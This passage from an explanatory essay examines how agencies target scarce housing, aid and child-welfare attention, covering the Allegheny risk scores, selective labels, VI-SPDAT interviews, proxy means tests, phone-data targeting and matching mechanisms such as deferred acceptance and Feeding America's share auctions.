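Some of the disagreement is about the objective. *AI Mismatches* (2025) observes that the AFST predicts removal as a proxy for long-term maltreatment, while workers focus on whether the child is safe now. In GroupLens' 2022 summary of research on the tool, one worker dismisses a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the family's present situation. The study behind that summary, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues), found that screeners' decisions produced smaller racial disparities than strictly following the score would have. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child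 Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found similar reasoning in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they departed from the scores, they said the algorithm relied too heavily on history and lacked context.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

An agency observes only what happened after the action it took. Write D_i = 1 if the agency acted on case i and 0 if it did not. In the notation used earlier for the four households, the record then contains

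Y_i = D_i·Y_i(1) + (1 − D_i)·Y_i(0)

and the other outcome is missing for good. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

The developers of the AFST had 82,211 records from 2010 to 2014, each covering one child on one call. They built the second version from the 45,801 records in which a screener had ordered an investigation. For the other 36,410, nobody knows whether an investigator would have found grounds for removal, yet the tool scores new calls whether or not a screener would order an investigation.

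For example, suppose there are 200 calls about families with identical files. In half of them the caller describes something alarming, and screeners investigate only those. Courts remove 40 children, so the model assigns files like these a 40% risk. If investigating the other 100 families would have led to 10 removals, the correct figure for such a file is 25%. The model's score is far too high for a family whose caller reported something minor, because the risk in that group is 10%.

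Treatment can distort a label even more than missing cases do. Suppose the town has been giving its flats to seriously ill people sleeping rough, and 10% of them are homeless a year later. It has given nothing to people moving between friends' sofas, and 30% of them are homeless a year later. A model trained to predict homelessness from these records ranks the sofa-surfers as needier, even if 70% of the rough sleepers would have stayed on the street without a flat. If the town followed this ranking, it would give sofa-surfers priority over the people whom flats had helped most.

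Developers can reduce the problem by recording what the agency did and predicting the outcome separately for each possible action. This works only if the file contains the reasons staff acted, and some reasons, such as an alarming phone call, may not be in it. A lottery among borderline applicants gives a cleaner comparison, because chance alone then decides which of them get housing.

### Predicting risk and predicting benefit

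Even a perfect forecast of what happens to people without help would not show how much help would benefit them. Among the four households in the earlier table, a risk score would rank the family facing eviction first, although the flat would benefit the young man more. Many scores in use predict risk. The Allegheny Housing Assessment, for example, ranks homeless applicants by their chances of jail, psychiatric hospital stays and frequent emergency-room visits, according to *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024).

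In 2019, Kube, Das and Fowler tested allocation by predicted benefit, using records from homelessness services in a large American city. They predicted each household's chance of becoming homeless again under each type of service, then hypothetically reassigned households while keeping the number of places fixed. The predicted number of families returning to homelessness fell substantially, but a significant fraction of households had a higher predicted chance of returning than under the real allocation. Ranking by benefit improves the total partly by moving places away from people who would gain less from them, and some of those people may be very badly off. The predictions also depend on past assignments, which staff did not make at random.

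People can supply some of what a risk score leaves out. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado, with 4,681 observations. The tool also scored the risk of removal within two years from 1 to 20. The Colorado workers discussed each family in teams of about five and were free to ignore the tool, whereas Allegheny's screeners face a default decision on the highest and lowest scores. Children whose teams had access to the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the control group, although the overall rate of investigation was the same.

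The improvement did not come from investigating more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the workers may have started from the family history and then considered whether a visit would change anything. They also estimate that workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate is weaker evidence than the trial, because legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided by itself.

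### When better prediction is worth paying for

Even with a good label, a more accurate model may be a poor use of money. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare it with hiring more people to look. An agency wants to find the worst-off share β of a population and can examine a share α of it, starting with the people its model ranks as worst off. The value V of the system is the fraction of the worst-off group that it examines. If outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves,

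V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) / β

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a cut-off on the bell curve, Φ₂ is the probability that two quantities with correlation ρ both fall below their cut-offs, and ρ² is R², the proportion of the variation in outcomes that the model explains.

Suppose the agency is looking for the worst-off fifth, can interview a fifth of applicants, and has a model with an R² of 0.25. The formula gives a V of 44%. Raising R² to 0.35 increases V to 49%, while interviewing 30% of applicants instead of 20% increases it to 58%. The extra interviews are therefore worth about two and a half times as much as the better model, and the agency should hire interviewers unless doing so costs more than about two and a half times as much as improving the model.

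When an agency is looking for a group that makes up between 3% and 50% of the population, and can examine no more people than the group contains, small increases in capacity help more than equal increases in R² if R² is between 0.15 and 0.85. Better prediction helps more when the model explains almost none of the variation, or when it explains nearly all of it and the agency can examine as many people as the group contains.

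One study used records of 274,515 German jobseekers to predict how long each would be out of work. Its model reached an R² of 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year. The 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells accounted for 28% of these long spells, and the top 25% accounted for 56%. An employment office would have to examine around 40% of jobseekers to find three-quarters of them. A simple decision tree that fits on a single sheet of paper found only 1% to 8% fewer of the long-term unemployed than the complex model.

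This result is about finding people, and it assumes that examining someone who turns out to be fine does no harm. That is reasonable for an interview with a job counsellor but not for a child-abuse investigation. If the town interviews more applicants, it will find more of the neediest households, but it can still house only forty. All of these calculations also treat the recorded outcome as the truth, so an agency using the wrong label could follow the advice perfectly and get better at finding the wrong people.

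### Checking the label against another measure

An agency can check for a bad label by comparing the system's scores with a measure of need that was not used in training. The developers of the AFST did this with records from the children's hospital that most local families use. The table gives the odds of a hospital visit after a high-risk call, relative to the odds after other calls.

| Reason for visit | Black children | Non-Black children |
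|---|---|---|
| Injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 0.90 | 1.68 |

High scores were associated with later injuries, which is evidence that the model predicts more than official behaviour. But the association was weaker for Black children. Most of this difference did not show up in the model's overall accuracy at predicting removal, which was 74% for Black children and 77% for the others.

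The cancer row is a control, because abuse does not cause cancer and a score that tracks abuse should not predict cancer visits. Vaithianathan and colleagues saw no strong correlation for children as a whole and took this as a sign that the tool identifies only abuse-related injuries. Among non-Black children, however, a high score went with 68% higher odds of a cancer visit, and the range of uncertainty for the odds ratio (1.16 to 2.43) does not include 1, which would mean no effect. Part of the link between scores and hospital visits in that group may therefore be unrelated to maltreatment.

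These ratios also don't compare children from different groups who have the same score, which is the comparison that matters most for fairness. Each ratio compares high-scoring children with other children in the same group, so a group in which many low-scoring children get hurt will have a low ratio even if its high-scoring children are in great danger. Obermeyer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the actual health of Black and White patients with the same score.

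The town could do the same with the households near the top of its list, where an error can change who gets a flat. It might send a nurse to the sixty highest-ranked households and compare the findings across groups with similar scores. If single men are in worse condition than families with the same score, the label understates single men's need. A second database of service use would be a poor substitute for the nurse's visits, because people who avoid services would appear to have little need in both databases.

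## Choosing the evidence: self-reports, records and neighbours

The town can't send a nurse to every applicant, so it has to get most of its evidence from cheaper sources. It can interview people, look them up in official records, list their possessions, analyse their phone use or ask their neighbours. These sources differ in how easily somebody can falsify them, whom they miss, and how much they take up applicants' time, intrude on their privacy and distress them.

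### The interview

Since 2012 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has required local homelessness systems to assess people in a standard way and put the most vulnerable first. Many adopted an interview called the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). Petry, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Associations Between the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool*, describe its 34 mostly yes-or-no questions about housing history, risks, daily life and health, which produce a score from 0 to 16. A score of 8 or more indicates permanent supportive housing, a lasting subsidy with support services. Scores from 4 to 7 indicate rapid rehousing, which pays rent for a limited time, and people who score below 4 usually get no subsidised housing. OrgCode, the consultancy that co-developed the tool, meant it as a quick screen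 before a fuller assessment, but some communities seem to have ranked people by the VI-SPDAT alone.

The scores are unstable. Homeless Hub's *New Research on the Reliability and Validity of the VI-SPDAT* (2018) reports that in one Midwestern county, 89% of people who took the interview twice got a different score the second time. That figure overstates the problem, because it includes one-point changes and because people's lives do change between interviews. Still, a single point separates a 7 from an 8. NLIHC's *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (2025) summarises a later study in Utah, which found that the questions in the short interview were not consistent enough with one another to measure one thing well. The longer version did better. Scores also agreed more when the same provider did both interviews, and agreement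 fell most when the interviews were six months to a year apart.

Some of the instability probably comes from people overstating or understating their problems. The interview asks about drug use, mental illness and trauma, and each admission adds points. People who are ashamed or afraid deny problems they have and so lose priority. *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019) quotes an assessor in Minnesota who thought some questions "even seem incriminating". According to one account from Minnesota, staff used to tell clients to appear free of problems so that programmes would accept them. Under the new system, clients who followed that advice would score lower and be less likely to get housing.

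Exaggeration is the other risk, and caseworkers may do some of it. Petry and colleagues report that earlier researchers suggested providers misreport scores to get their clients housed. Multnomah County's *Guide to Conducting the Coordinated Access Tools* (2025) warns assessors in Portland, Oregon, that they may lose access to the system if they coach people's answers. These errors don't cancel out, because a client with a trusted caseworker who knows the scoring will tend to have an advantage over one who distrusts the interviewer, whatever their needs.

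Wilkey and colleagues compared scores by race in four communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington. People of colour scored lower on average, and race predicted the answers on 11 of the 16 subscales, most of which captured problems that White people were more likely to report. This gap alone does not prove bias, because the groups might differ in need. In *Chronically Inaccurate?*, Rehn (2026) used 57,767 records from Utah and found that people of colour, men, older people and veterans all received lower scores than their counterparts, despite often facing higher risk. People of colour who got no housing also had one of the highest rates of return to shelters.

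The interview scores do have some predictive value. Across 16 communities, Petry and colleagues found that people with higher scores returned to homelessness more often, whatever kind of housing they had moved into.

Los Angeles kept its interview but revised it. USC's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* cut the 35 questions to 19, keeping those that helped predict events in county records such as jail stays, hospitalisations and deaths. A panel that included people who had been homeless then reworded most of the remaining questions. The city's homelessness agency also stopped ranking people by score and now uses it only to decide who is eligible, according to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025). A one-point error is therefore harmless for most applicants, but those near the cut-off have more to gain from an extra point.

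### Allegheny County's switch to records

Allegheny County, which also runs the child-welfare score from the previous section, dropped the VI-SPDAT in August 2020. Its replacement, the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), uses records that public agencies already hold, including shelter stays, jail bookings, medical claims and child-welfare referrals. Most applicants no longer sit through a long interview about the worst events of their lives, but they cannot opt out of the AHA, because the county uses it wherever it has enough data.

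The AHA predicts what will happen to a person over the next 12 months without housing and turns the predictions into a score from 1 to 10. It originally predicted three outcomes, and an update added homelessness as a fourth. The table uses two 2026 documents from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The VI-SPDAT's results come from *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, and the other figures come from *Allegheny Housing Assessment*, the methodology report on the update.

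| Outcome within 12 months | Share of applicants | AUC of VI-SPDAT | AUC of AHA before update | AUC of AHA after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health inpatient stay | 12% | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Four or more emergency-room visits | 24% | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Jail booking | 16% | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Shelter stay or contact with street outreach | 32% | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant who later went to jail had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant who did not, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

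For five years, the county ranked people for housing with a score that was barely better than chance at predicting who would be homeless in a year's time (bottom row). The AHA was predicting jail and hospital use, as its developers had trained it to do. After the update, 58% of people with a score of 10 had a shelter stay or outreach contact within a year, compared with 32% of all applicants. Even so, those top scorers account for only 16% of the people who became homeless again.

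Retraining the model was awkward because the county had used the old scores to decide who got housing, and housing changes the outcomes. This is the selective labels problem again. The county's analysts trained only on people who had not received housing, and gave extra weight to those who most resembled the people who had. In the standard form of this method, someone who had a probability p of getting housing but missed out is counted 1 / (1 − p) times. If p was 80%, that person counts as five people, representing themselves and four similar people who were housed. If p was 10%, the weight is only 1.1. The county estimated p from earlier scores, chronic homelessness, membership of a priority group and the identity of the caseworker. The correction fails if staff chose people for reasons that none of these facts reflect. It also fails if every applicant of some type got housing, because the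 training data then includes nobody of that type.

The county justified the new outcome by citing evidence that its housing programmes "effectively eliminate" the risk of future homelessness. If they did, each person's risk without housing would equal the benefit of housing them, so predicting risk would also predict benefit. Rehn reports smaller effects in Utah, where rapid rehousing reduced the risk of returning to a shelter by 65% and permanent supportive housing reduced it by 72%. A ranking by risk would still match a ranking by benefit if housing cut everyone's risk by the same proportion, but an average cannot show whether it does.

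Homelessness now makes up half of the score and the other outcomes a sixth each. As a result, women's share of the single adults with the top score fell from 30% to 23%, and their share of the families most likely to get housing fell from 83% to 71%. The county attributes this to men's higher risk of homelessness (38% in a year, against 26% for women). It concludes that the update does not "substantially shift the allocation of resources", which is hard to reconcile with these declines. The measure also misses women who go back to a violent partner or sleep on a friend's floor, because they don't enter a shelter or meet an outreach worker. The county reserves some beds for people fleeing domestic violence, which should limit the harm.

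### Who is missing from the records

Records are harder to falsify than interview answers, since few applicants can forge a hospital claim or a jail booking. But records are less reliable than interviews for people who avoid services, and the AHA has only a crude check for this, which is whether the person has had an identity number in the county's database for at least 90 days. Someone who has had a number for years but avoids doctors and shelters still passes. The county also trained the hospital and emergency-room models only on people enrolled in Medicaid, because it has no access to other people's medical claims.

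For people with thin records, staff use a shorter questionnaire, the Alt-AHA, made from the most predictive VI-SPDAT questions. They also use it for people who have recently moved to the county, have lived there on and off, or are fleeing domestic violence and may have been unable to seek help. The county expected to lack enough data in about 5% of cases. After the launch, staff used the questionnaire in 399 of 2,219 assessments of single adults (18%), though not always because data were missing. The questionnaire's AUC for predicting homelessness is only 0.55.

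This fallback affected racial disparities. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* compared assessments of single adults before and after the switch. It is the main outside study of the change, but it isn't fully independent because its co-author Rhema Vaithianathan led the AHA's development. Under the VI-SPDAT, Black clients averaged 7.5 points and White clients 8.4. Staff treated people with the same score alike, so Black clients' lower scores led to less help. Housing programmes enrolled 14.5% of Black clients and 17.6% of White clients.

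The AHA removed the gap in scores between Black and White clients, but a gap in enrolment remained. After the switch, enrolment rose to 19.5% for Black clients and 23.3% for White clients. Among those whom staff ranked by AHA score, the two groups enrolled at similar rates. Among those who took the questionnaire, 15.4% of Black clients and 30.0% of White clients enrolled. White clients were twice as likely to take it, mostly because the county had less data on them.

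One rule may have added to this. Anyone who takes the questionnaire keeps the higher of their two scores, and among these clients the two scores were essentially uncorrelated. If both scores were random and evenly spread from 1 to 10, a single score would average 5.5, but the higher of the two would average 7.15, and the chance of a 10 would rise from 10% to 19%. The rule protects people whose records wrongly make them look healthy, but it also gives an advantage to anyone who gets a second score.

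The evidence on the questionnaire is weak. The difference in enrolment was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for chronic homelessness, veteran status and other facts that affect eligibility, and the pandemic began shortly before the switch. But an agency that audits only its main model could easily overlook a disparity introduced by the backup.

### Guessing income from possessions

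Allegheny County can rely on records because its agencies write so much down. In poorer countries most people work informally, and tax offices have no record of what they earn. Many governments use a proxy means test instead. Interviewers go door to door noting things like roof material, refrigerators and motorbikes. A formula fitted to a smaller, more detailed survey then predicts each household's income from the answers, and households whose predicted income falls below a cut-off get help.

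Suppose a formula starts at $60 per person a month, adds $15 for a refrigerator and $25 for a motorbike, and subtracts $8 for each child. Aid goes to households below $70. A family with two children, a refrigerator and a motorbike comes out at $84 and gets nothing. If it hides the motorbike behind a neighbour's house, it comes out at $59 and qualifies. It could also sell the motorbike, which would be worse, because the family may need it to get to work.

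Colombia's version, SISBEN, gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. City families with 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The national government wrote the questionnaire and the scoring program, but municipalities ran the interviews and processed the answers. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined records covering about 18 million people in urban areas. After municipal officials learned the formula, some time after July 1997, families' scores began to cluster just below the cut-off, and the number of families fell sharply right after 47. Separate household surveys, in which nobody had anything to gain, showed no such drop.

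Camacho and Conover also looked for municipalities where many families had given almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97% scored below the cut-off. The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers rather than the scores. Some families lied too, but the pattern suggests that politicians were responsible for much of the cheating. The drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were close, and it seems to have been smaller where more people read newspapers and more community groups kept watch.

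In Indonesia the results look much more reassuring. For *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (2020), Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues worked with the government to add questions to its 2015 census of the poor, which reached 25 million households. Interviewers asked about flat-screen televisions in randomly chosen provinces and about the number of rooms elsewhere. They also used a second pair of questions, about phone SIM cards and toilets. In a separate national survey about six months later, households in the television provinces were 16% less likely to report owning a flat-screen, though shops there had sold just as many as shops elsewhere. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that at least 94% of the drop came from changes in reporting rather than ownership. The drop had disappeared a year later. SIM card ownership did not fall either.

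The Indonesian experiment found misreporting, even in a survey that the government does not use to allocate aid, but it did not find people giving up useful things to look poor. The Colombian study instead measured the answers that officials had on file. Banerjee and colleagues did not test whether anyone had altered the Indonesian census itself.

The two countries also gave people different opportunities to manipulate the data. Indonesia kept its formula secret, so a household could only guess whether a television counted, and giving one up meant losing it for a benefit that might not come. Colombian officials knew the formula and the cut-off, and could alter many families' answers with little effort or risk, hoping for votes in return. Secrecy probably helped in Indonesia, but it also prevents families from spotting mistakes in their own scores. The Colombian evidence suggests that keeping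 the people who gain from a favourable score away from the data is a precaution with fewer drawbacks.

### Phone records in Togo

During the pandemic in 2020, Togo's government wanted to send cash to poor people quickly but had no registry of who they were. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the government used mobile-phone records to identify them in the country's poorest areas. Researchers surveyed a sample of phone users about their living standards, trained a model to predict the answers from patterns of calls, texts and other use, and applied it to everyone who signed up. Applicants registered and received the money by phone, so they didn't have to queue or be interviewed at home.

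The phone model did fairly well compared with the obvious alternative, paying people in the poorest places or occupations. It made 4% to 21% fewer exclusion errors than the geographic options the government had considered. But it made 9% to 35% more than methods based on a full household registry, which Togo didn't have, would have made. These percentages are relative, so if a geographic rule missed 60 of every 100 poor people, a 10% reduction would still leave 54 without help.

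People without a phone were outside the system, and they are likely to be among the poorest. Shared phones are also a problem, because one set of records then describes several people. The method makes sense in an emergency, when a door-to-door census would take months and the realistic alternative is a cruder rule, but a permanent programme has time to do the census.

### Asking the neighbours

Neighbours often know things that forms don't record, such as who has just lost a job or whose son sends money home. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) tested this in 640 Indonesian villages. Some villages used a proxy means test, some held meetings where residents ranked every household from richest to poorest, and some combined the two methods. Judged by household spending, the test misclassified about 30% of households and the meetings about 33%.

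The villagers nonetheless preferred the results of the meetings. Capture by local elites did not explain the extra errors. Residents seemed instead to judge poverty by a household's ability to earn as well as its current spending, so whether those three points count as errors depends on how the programme defines need. However, the benefit was a single payment of about $3, and people might rank one another less honestly if a home were at stake.

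If the neighbours are also applicants, each has a reason to run the others down. Niemeyer and Preusser (2025), in *Optimal Allocation with Peer Information*, work out what an agency can do about it. Their condition for honesty is

q_i(θ_i, θ_−i) = q_i(θ′_i, θ_−i)

where q_i is person i's chance of getting the good, θ_i is what i truly knows, θ′_i is any false report, and θ_−i is what everyone else reports. Nothing a person says may change that person's own chance, although it may change how the remaining chances are shared among the others.

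The simplest way to meet this condition is a jury. The agency picks some people as jurors, who cannot win, and the rest compete without being asked anything. This wastes what the competitors know, and it may exclude the neediest person in the village by making them a juror. The best possible rules avoid some of this waste, but they are too complicated to use, so Niemeyer and Preusser propose a simpler one.

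Suppose one flat is available. The agency ranks each household using only what the others report about it, then draws one of the top ten places at random. It then checks whether the household in that place would still be in the top ten if it had praised its rivals as highly as possible. If so, the household gets the flat; otherwise the agency keeps it back. A household that would pass the check has a one-in-ten chance whatever it says, and one that would fail has no chance, so no household can improve its chances by running down a neighbour. If eight of the ten would pass, the flat stays empty 20% of the time. That waste shrinks when no single household's opinion affects many others, as in a large town where each family knows only a few neighbours.

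The rule makes lying pointless for people who care only about their own chances, but gives them no reason to tell the truth. It also does not stop a woman from praising her sister. It works only if neighbours know the applicant, which rules out many newcomers and people sleeping rough. Applicants may also not want their neighbours discussing their debts.

A town that uses several of these sources should choose ones that fail for different people, and decide in advance what happens when the sources conflict.

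| Source | Main weakness | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | People hide stigmatised problems, and caseworkers can coach answers | Ask fewer, tested questions, and repeat the interview within six months, ideally with the same interviewer |
| Service records | People who avoid services look healthy | Offer a fallback assessment, and audit its results separately |
| Proxy means test | Officials who know the formula can alter answers | Keep the data away from anyone who gains from the scores, and look for scores bunched at the cut-off |
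| Phone data | People without their own phone drop out | Provide another way to apply, and replace the model with a household survey when time allows |
| Neighbours | Rivals and relatives have a stake, and newcomers are unknown | Prevent reports from affecting the reporter's own chances, and assess newcomers another way |

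## Choosing an allocation rule that keeps honesty safe

Once the town has its evidence, it needs a rule for deciding who gets which flat. Applicants know which flats they prefer and how badly they need one, but the town does not. Matching theory, the branch of economics that studies how to assign people to places without using prices, has largely solved how to learn preferences. But its rules take each applicant's priority as given, so they do not stop people from exaggerating their need.

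Camden, a London borough, collects the two kinds of information separately, using bids to learn what applicants prefer and points as a proxy for need. *Choice Errors and Choice Restrictions in Public Housing Allocation* (Naik and Thakral, 2026) describes how the council awards points for homelessness, overcrowding, domestic violence and illness that bad housing makes worse. Each week the council advertises its vacant homes, and applicants can usually bid for up to three of them. A bid is an expression of interest and costs nothing. The council offers each home to the bidder with the most points.

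### Why flats are easier than votes

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Novikov dates to 1973–75, limits what any group can learn by asking its members to rank the options. Suppose a group uses its members' rankings to choose one outcome for everybody, at least three outcomes can win, and members may rank them in any order. Then either one member's ranking always decides the outcome, or somebody can sometimes gain by giving a false ranking. For example, a voter may rank their second choice first because their favourite has no chance of winning.

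Flats largely escape the theorem because households mostly care only about their own. An outcome here is a complete list of who lives where, and a household is indifferent between all the lists that give it the same flat. Its ranking of outcomes therefore cannot take just any form, and this leaves room for honest rules. (If two sisters want to live near each other, the problem comes back.)

The simplest rule that makes honesty safe is serial dictatorship. The town puts the households in order. The first picks any flat, the second picks from what remains, and so on until the flats run out. Nothing a household says about flats affects when its turn comes or what is left by then, so it does best to pick its real favourite from those remaining.

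To see what this guarantee leaves out, write P_i for household i's true ranking of the flats, P′_i for a false one, and π for everyone's priorities. Serial dictatorship meets the earlier condition for strategyproofness in this form:

u_i(F(P_i, P_−i; π)) ≥ u_i(F(P′_i, P_−i; π))

The same picking order π appears on both sides, so the guarantee covers lies about which flats a household prefers but not lies that change π. If the order comes from a need score, a household that inflates its score from 55 to 65 picks earlier and from more flats. Drawing the order by lot removes the incentive to inflate the score, but it ignores need.

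### Deferred acceptance

A single order can't put disabled applicants first for step-free flats and families first for large ones. If the town wants both, it can use deferred acceptance, which allows a separate priority list for each flat. Many school systems use it, and a masterclass from ABFER, an economics research bureau in Singapore, sets out the steps for schools. Here is the same procedure with three applicants and two flats.

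| Applicant | First choice | Second choice | Priority for step-free flat | Priority for large flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | Large | Step-free | 1st | 2nd |
| Ella | Step-free | Large | 3rd | 1st |
| Farid | Step-free | Large | 2nd | 3rd |

1. Everyone applies for their first choice. Dev provisionally gets the large flat. Farid outranks Ella for the step-free flat, so the town rejects her.
2. Ella applies for the large flat, where she outranks Dev, and he loses it.
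3. Dev applies for the step-free flat and displaces Farid.
4. Farid applies for the large flat, but Ella outranks him. He has no choices left, so the procedure stops and the provisional offers become final.

Dev gets the step-free flat, Ella gets the large one and Farid gets nothing. This allocation is stable, meaning that nobody has lost a flat to someone with lower priority for it. Applicants can safely rank flats honestly because no offer is final until the end. An applicant who ranks an unlikely flat first and doesn't get it competes for their next choice on the same terms as someone who listed that flat first.

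Under an older rule, the Boston mechanism, schools make final offers in every round, so a family that lists a popular school first and is rejected may find its second choice already full. Families therefore have to choose strategically, but Tokarski notes from earlier research that their choices can then show how strongly they prefer a school, which choices under deferred acceptance cannot. Limiting applications also makes honesty unsafe. A Camden applicant with three bids a week has to guess which homes they could get.

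### Trading flats and kidneys

Dev and Ella both want to swap. Deferred acceptance prevents this because Farid is ahead of Ella for the step-free flat. Top trading cycles, another rule that is strategyproof in preferences, puts such trades ahead of priorities like Farid's. The rule is easiest to explain using tenants who already have homes.

| Tenant | Lives in | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
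|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Ash House | Birch | Ash | Cedar |
| Beth | Birch House | Cedar | Birch | Ash |
| Carla | Cedar House | Ash | Cedar | Birch |

No two of these tenants can both gain by swapping, because every two-way swap would leave one of them with their last choice. Under the rule, each tenant points to whoever holds their favourite flat. Amir points to Beth, Beth to Carla, and Carla to Amir. This forms a loop, so all three trade and get their first choice. With more tenants, those in a loop trade and leave, and the rest point again among the flats that remain. Some tenants will point to themselves and keep the flat they have.

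Now suppose Carla likes Birch House best. She and Beth point to each other and trade, and Amir keeps his flat in Ash House although he wanted Beth's. He couldn't have stopped this by lying, because Beth and Carla would have pointed to each other whatever he said. In general, a tenant cannot break up loops that form without them, and pointing honestly gets them the best flat still available to them.

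For empty flats, the town can treat the person at the top of each flat's priority list as its owner. Dev is top for the step-free flat and Ella for the large one, so they trade and both get their first choice. Farid loses out, even though he ranks above Ella for the step-free flat she receives. This version also makes false priority claims more valuable. If Dev had exaggerated a bad knee to top the step-free list, the lie would have won him the large flat, for which a bad knee is irrelevant.

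Kidney exchange uses the same idea. Many patients have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but is medically incompatible. If Amir's donor suits Carla, Carla's suits Beth and Beth's suits Amir, all three patients can have a transplant. Hospitals operate on everyone at about the same time so that no donor can back out after their own relative has received a kidney, which usually limits these loops to two or three pairs. Doctors can test compatibility, so patients can't easily lie about it. But a patient without a willing donor has nothing to trade, however ill they are.

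### Feeding America's currency

None of these rules measures how much anyone needs the good. An artificial currency can partly reveal this when the same people keep coming back for different goods.

Feeding America is a US charity that distributes donated food among more than 200 regional food banks. Until 2005 it offered each truckload to the food bank at the head of a queue. A food bank's place depended on how much food it had received relative to its "Goal Factor", roughly the number of poor people in its area. Food banks got about three-quarters of their food from other donors, and the charity knew little about what they had in stock. Prendergast (2017) recalls in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* that the charity offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. A food bank that refused a load still lost its turn.

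Prendergast helped design the replacement, called the Choice System. Food banks bid for truckloads with "shares", a currency that buys nothing else. Each starts with a budget proportional to its Goal Factor. Sealed auctions close twice every weekday, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. At midnight the charity returns the day's spent shares to all the food banks, again in proportion to Goal Factor. If 10,000 shares were spent that day, a food bank with 2% of the total Goal Factor gets 200, regardless of how much it spent.

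Smaller food banks can borrow shares without interest, and several can bid together for one truckload. Bids can go as low as −2,000 shares, so the charity can reward a food bank for collecting something nobody wants.

The auction is not strategyproof, because a bidder who pays its own bid should offer a little less than the load is worth to it. Prendergast argued for charging the winner the second-highest bid, which reduces the need for strategy, but the other designers thought "you pay what you bid" was clearer. The system still works well, because a food bank that wins cereal by exaggerating its desire for it has fewer shares left for everything else.

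The prices showed that foods differed widely in value, which the old queue did not account for. A pound of cereal sold for as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, mainly because food banks already had plenty of produce. Food banks that were short of food received 66% more of the cheaper foods than before and 10% more of the expensive ones, partly because better-supplied food banks left shares unspent, which kept prices down. By 2017, no food bank had appealed to the committee that hears complaints of unfairness.

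Altmann's *Choice by Design* is a more independent check. It uses bids from 2014 to 2017 to estimate what each food bank needed, then simulates the old queue. It estimates that the gain from the Choice System was equivalent to a 32.7% increase in the amount of food, and that 87.9% of food banks were better off. About 36% of the gain came from letting food banks show how much they wanted each load, and another 48% came from auctioning loads in batches, so that food banks could compare them before bidding. A charity that can't run a currency might therefore still gain by offering donations in daily batches, although Altmann's estimate is for batches combined with bidding. The system was still running in late 2025, when Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* reported on a Missouri bidder who won a truck of snacks for 3,000 shares.

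Bids reveal whether a food bank prefers cereal to produce, or food today to food next month. The food bank's overall claim still depends mostly on the Goal Factor, which doesn't account for how generous local donors are. Tokarski suggests also auctioning mixed loads, which would sell at a discount and so help food banks that are short of everything. Tokarski also proves that giving groups different budgets but the same prices is almost never the best possible policy. For instance, food banks in farming areas may have plenty of vegetables but few tins, so reserving some tins for them could be better than giving them more shares to bid with.

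Prendergast attributes the success to two unusual conditions: food arrives constantly, and the food banks expect to keep bidding indefinitely. This is consistent with the theory. With two claimants, the repeated rule that Balseiro and colleagues designed falls short of the ideal allocation by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to the next round relative to this one. If the town gave each of its hundred households 100 points to bid for a flat, nearly all would bid everything because they would have nothing to save for.

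### Waiting, queues and hassle

People who cannot pay money for something can still spend time and effort to get it. Economists call a deliberate burden of this kind an ordeal. It works if people in need are more willing to put up with it than others are.

Suppose a charity makes people queue for four hours for a food parcel. The parcel is worth £90 to a pensioner with empty cupboards who values her time at £5 an hour, so she queues. It is worth £40 to a man who would lose £15 an hour in wages, so he stays away, as the charity hoped. But it is also worth £90 to a single mother who must pay £25 an hour for childcare, and she stays away too. The ordeal screens people by the cost of their time as well as by their need, and the hours they spend queuing benefit nobody.

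Housing waiting lists impose a different ordeal, because applicants have to live somewhere else in the meantime. Those with a tolerable home can wait for a good flat, while those without one take the first offer. Applicants who move often and miss the council's letters also tend to drop off the list, and poorer applicants move more often.

*Targeting In-Kind Transfers Through Market Design* (Waldinger, 2019) studies how much choice a waiting list should give applicants. New York lets applicants choose a housing development and wait for it. Miami offers the first available flat anywhere and removes anyone who refuses it. People who already have somewhere decent to live can refuse more easily, so Miami's rule should leave more flats for the worst off, but in places they may not like.

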